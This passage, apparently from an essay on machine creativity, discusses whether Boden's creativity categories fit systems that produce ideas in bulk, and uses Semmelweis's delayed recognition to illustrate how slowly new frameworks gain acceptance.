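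*Disclosure and dissolution* (2026) objects that Boden's categories may not suit systems that produce ideas in huge numbers, because she built them around human creators, for whom transformation is rare and takes great effort. The volume does create a practical problem, because a new framework is useful only if people notice it among everything else. Recognition can be slow even when the source is human. Ignaz Semmelweis's contemporaries reviled him for saying that doctors could prevent childbed fever by washing their hands, and recognised the value of his idea only after his death. Most new branches of mathematics would probably look like odd solutions to old problems if people judged them within a few months, whoever had started them.
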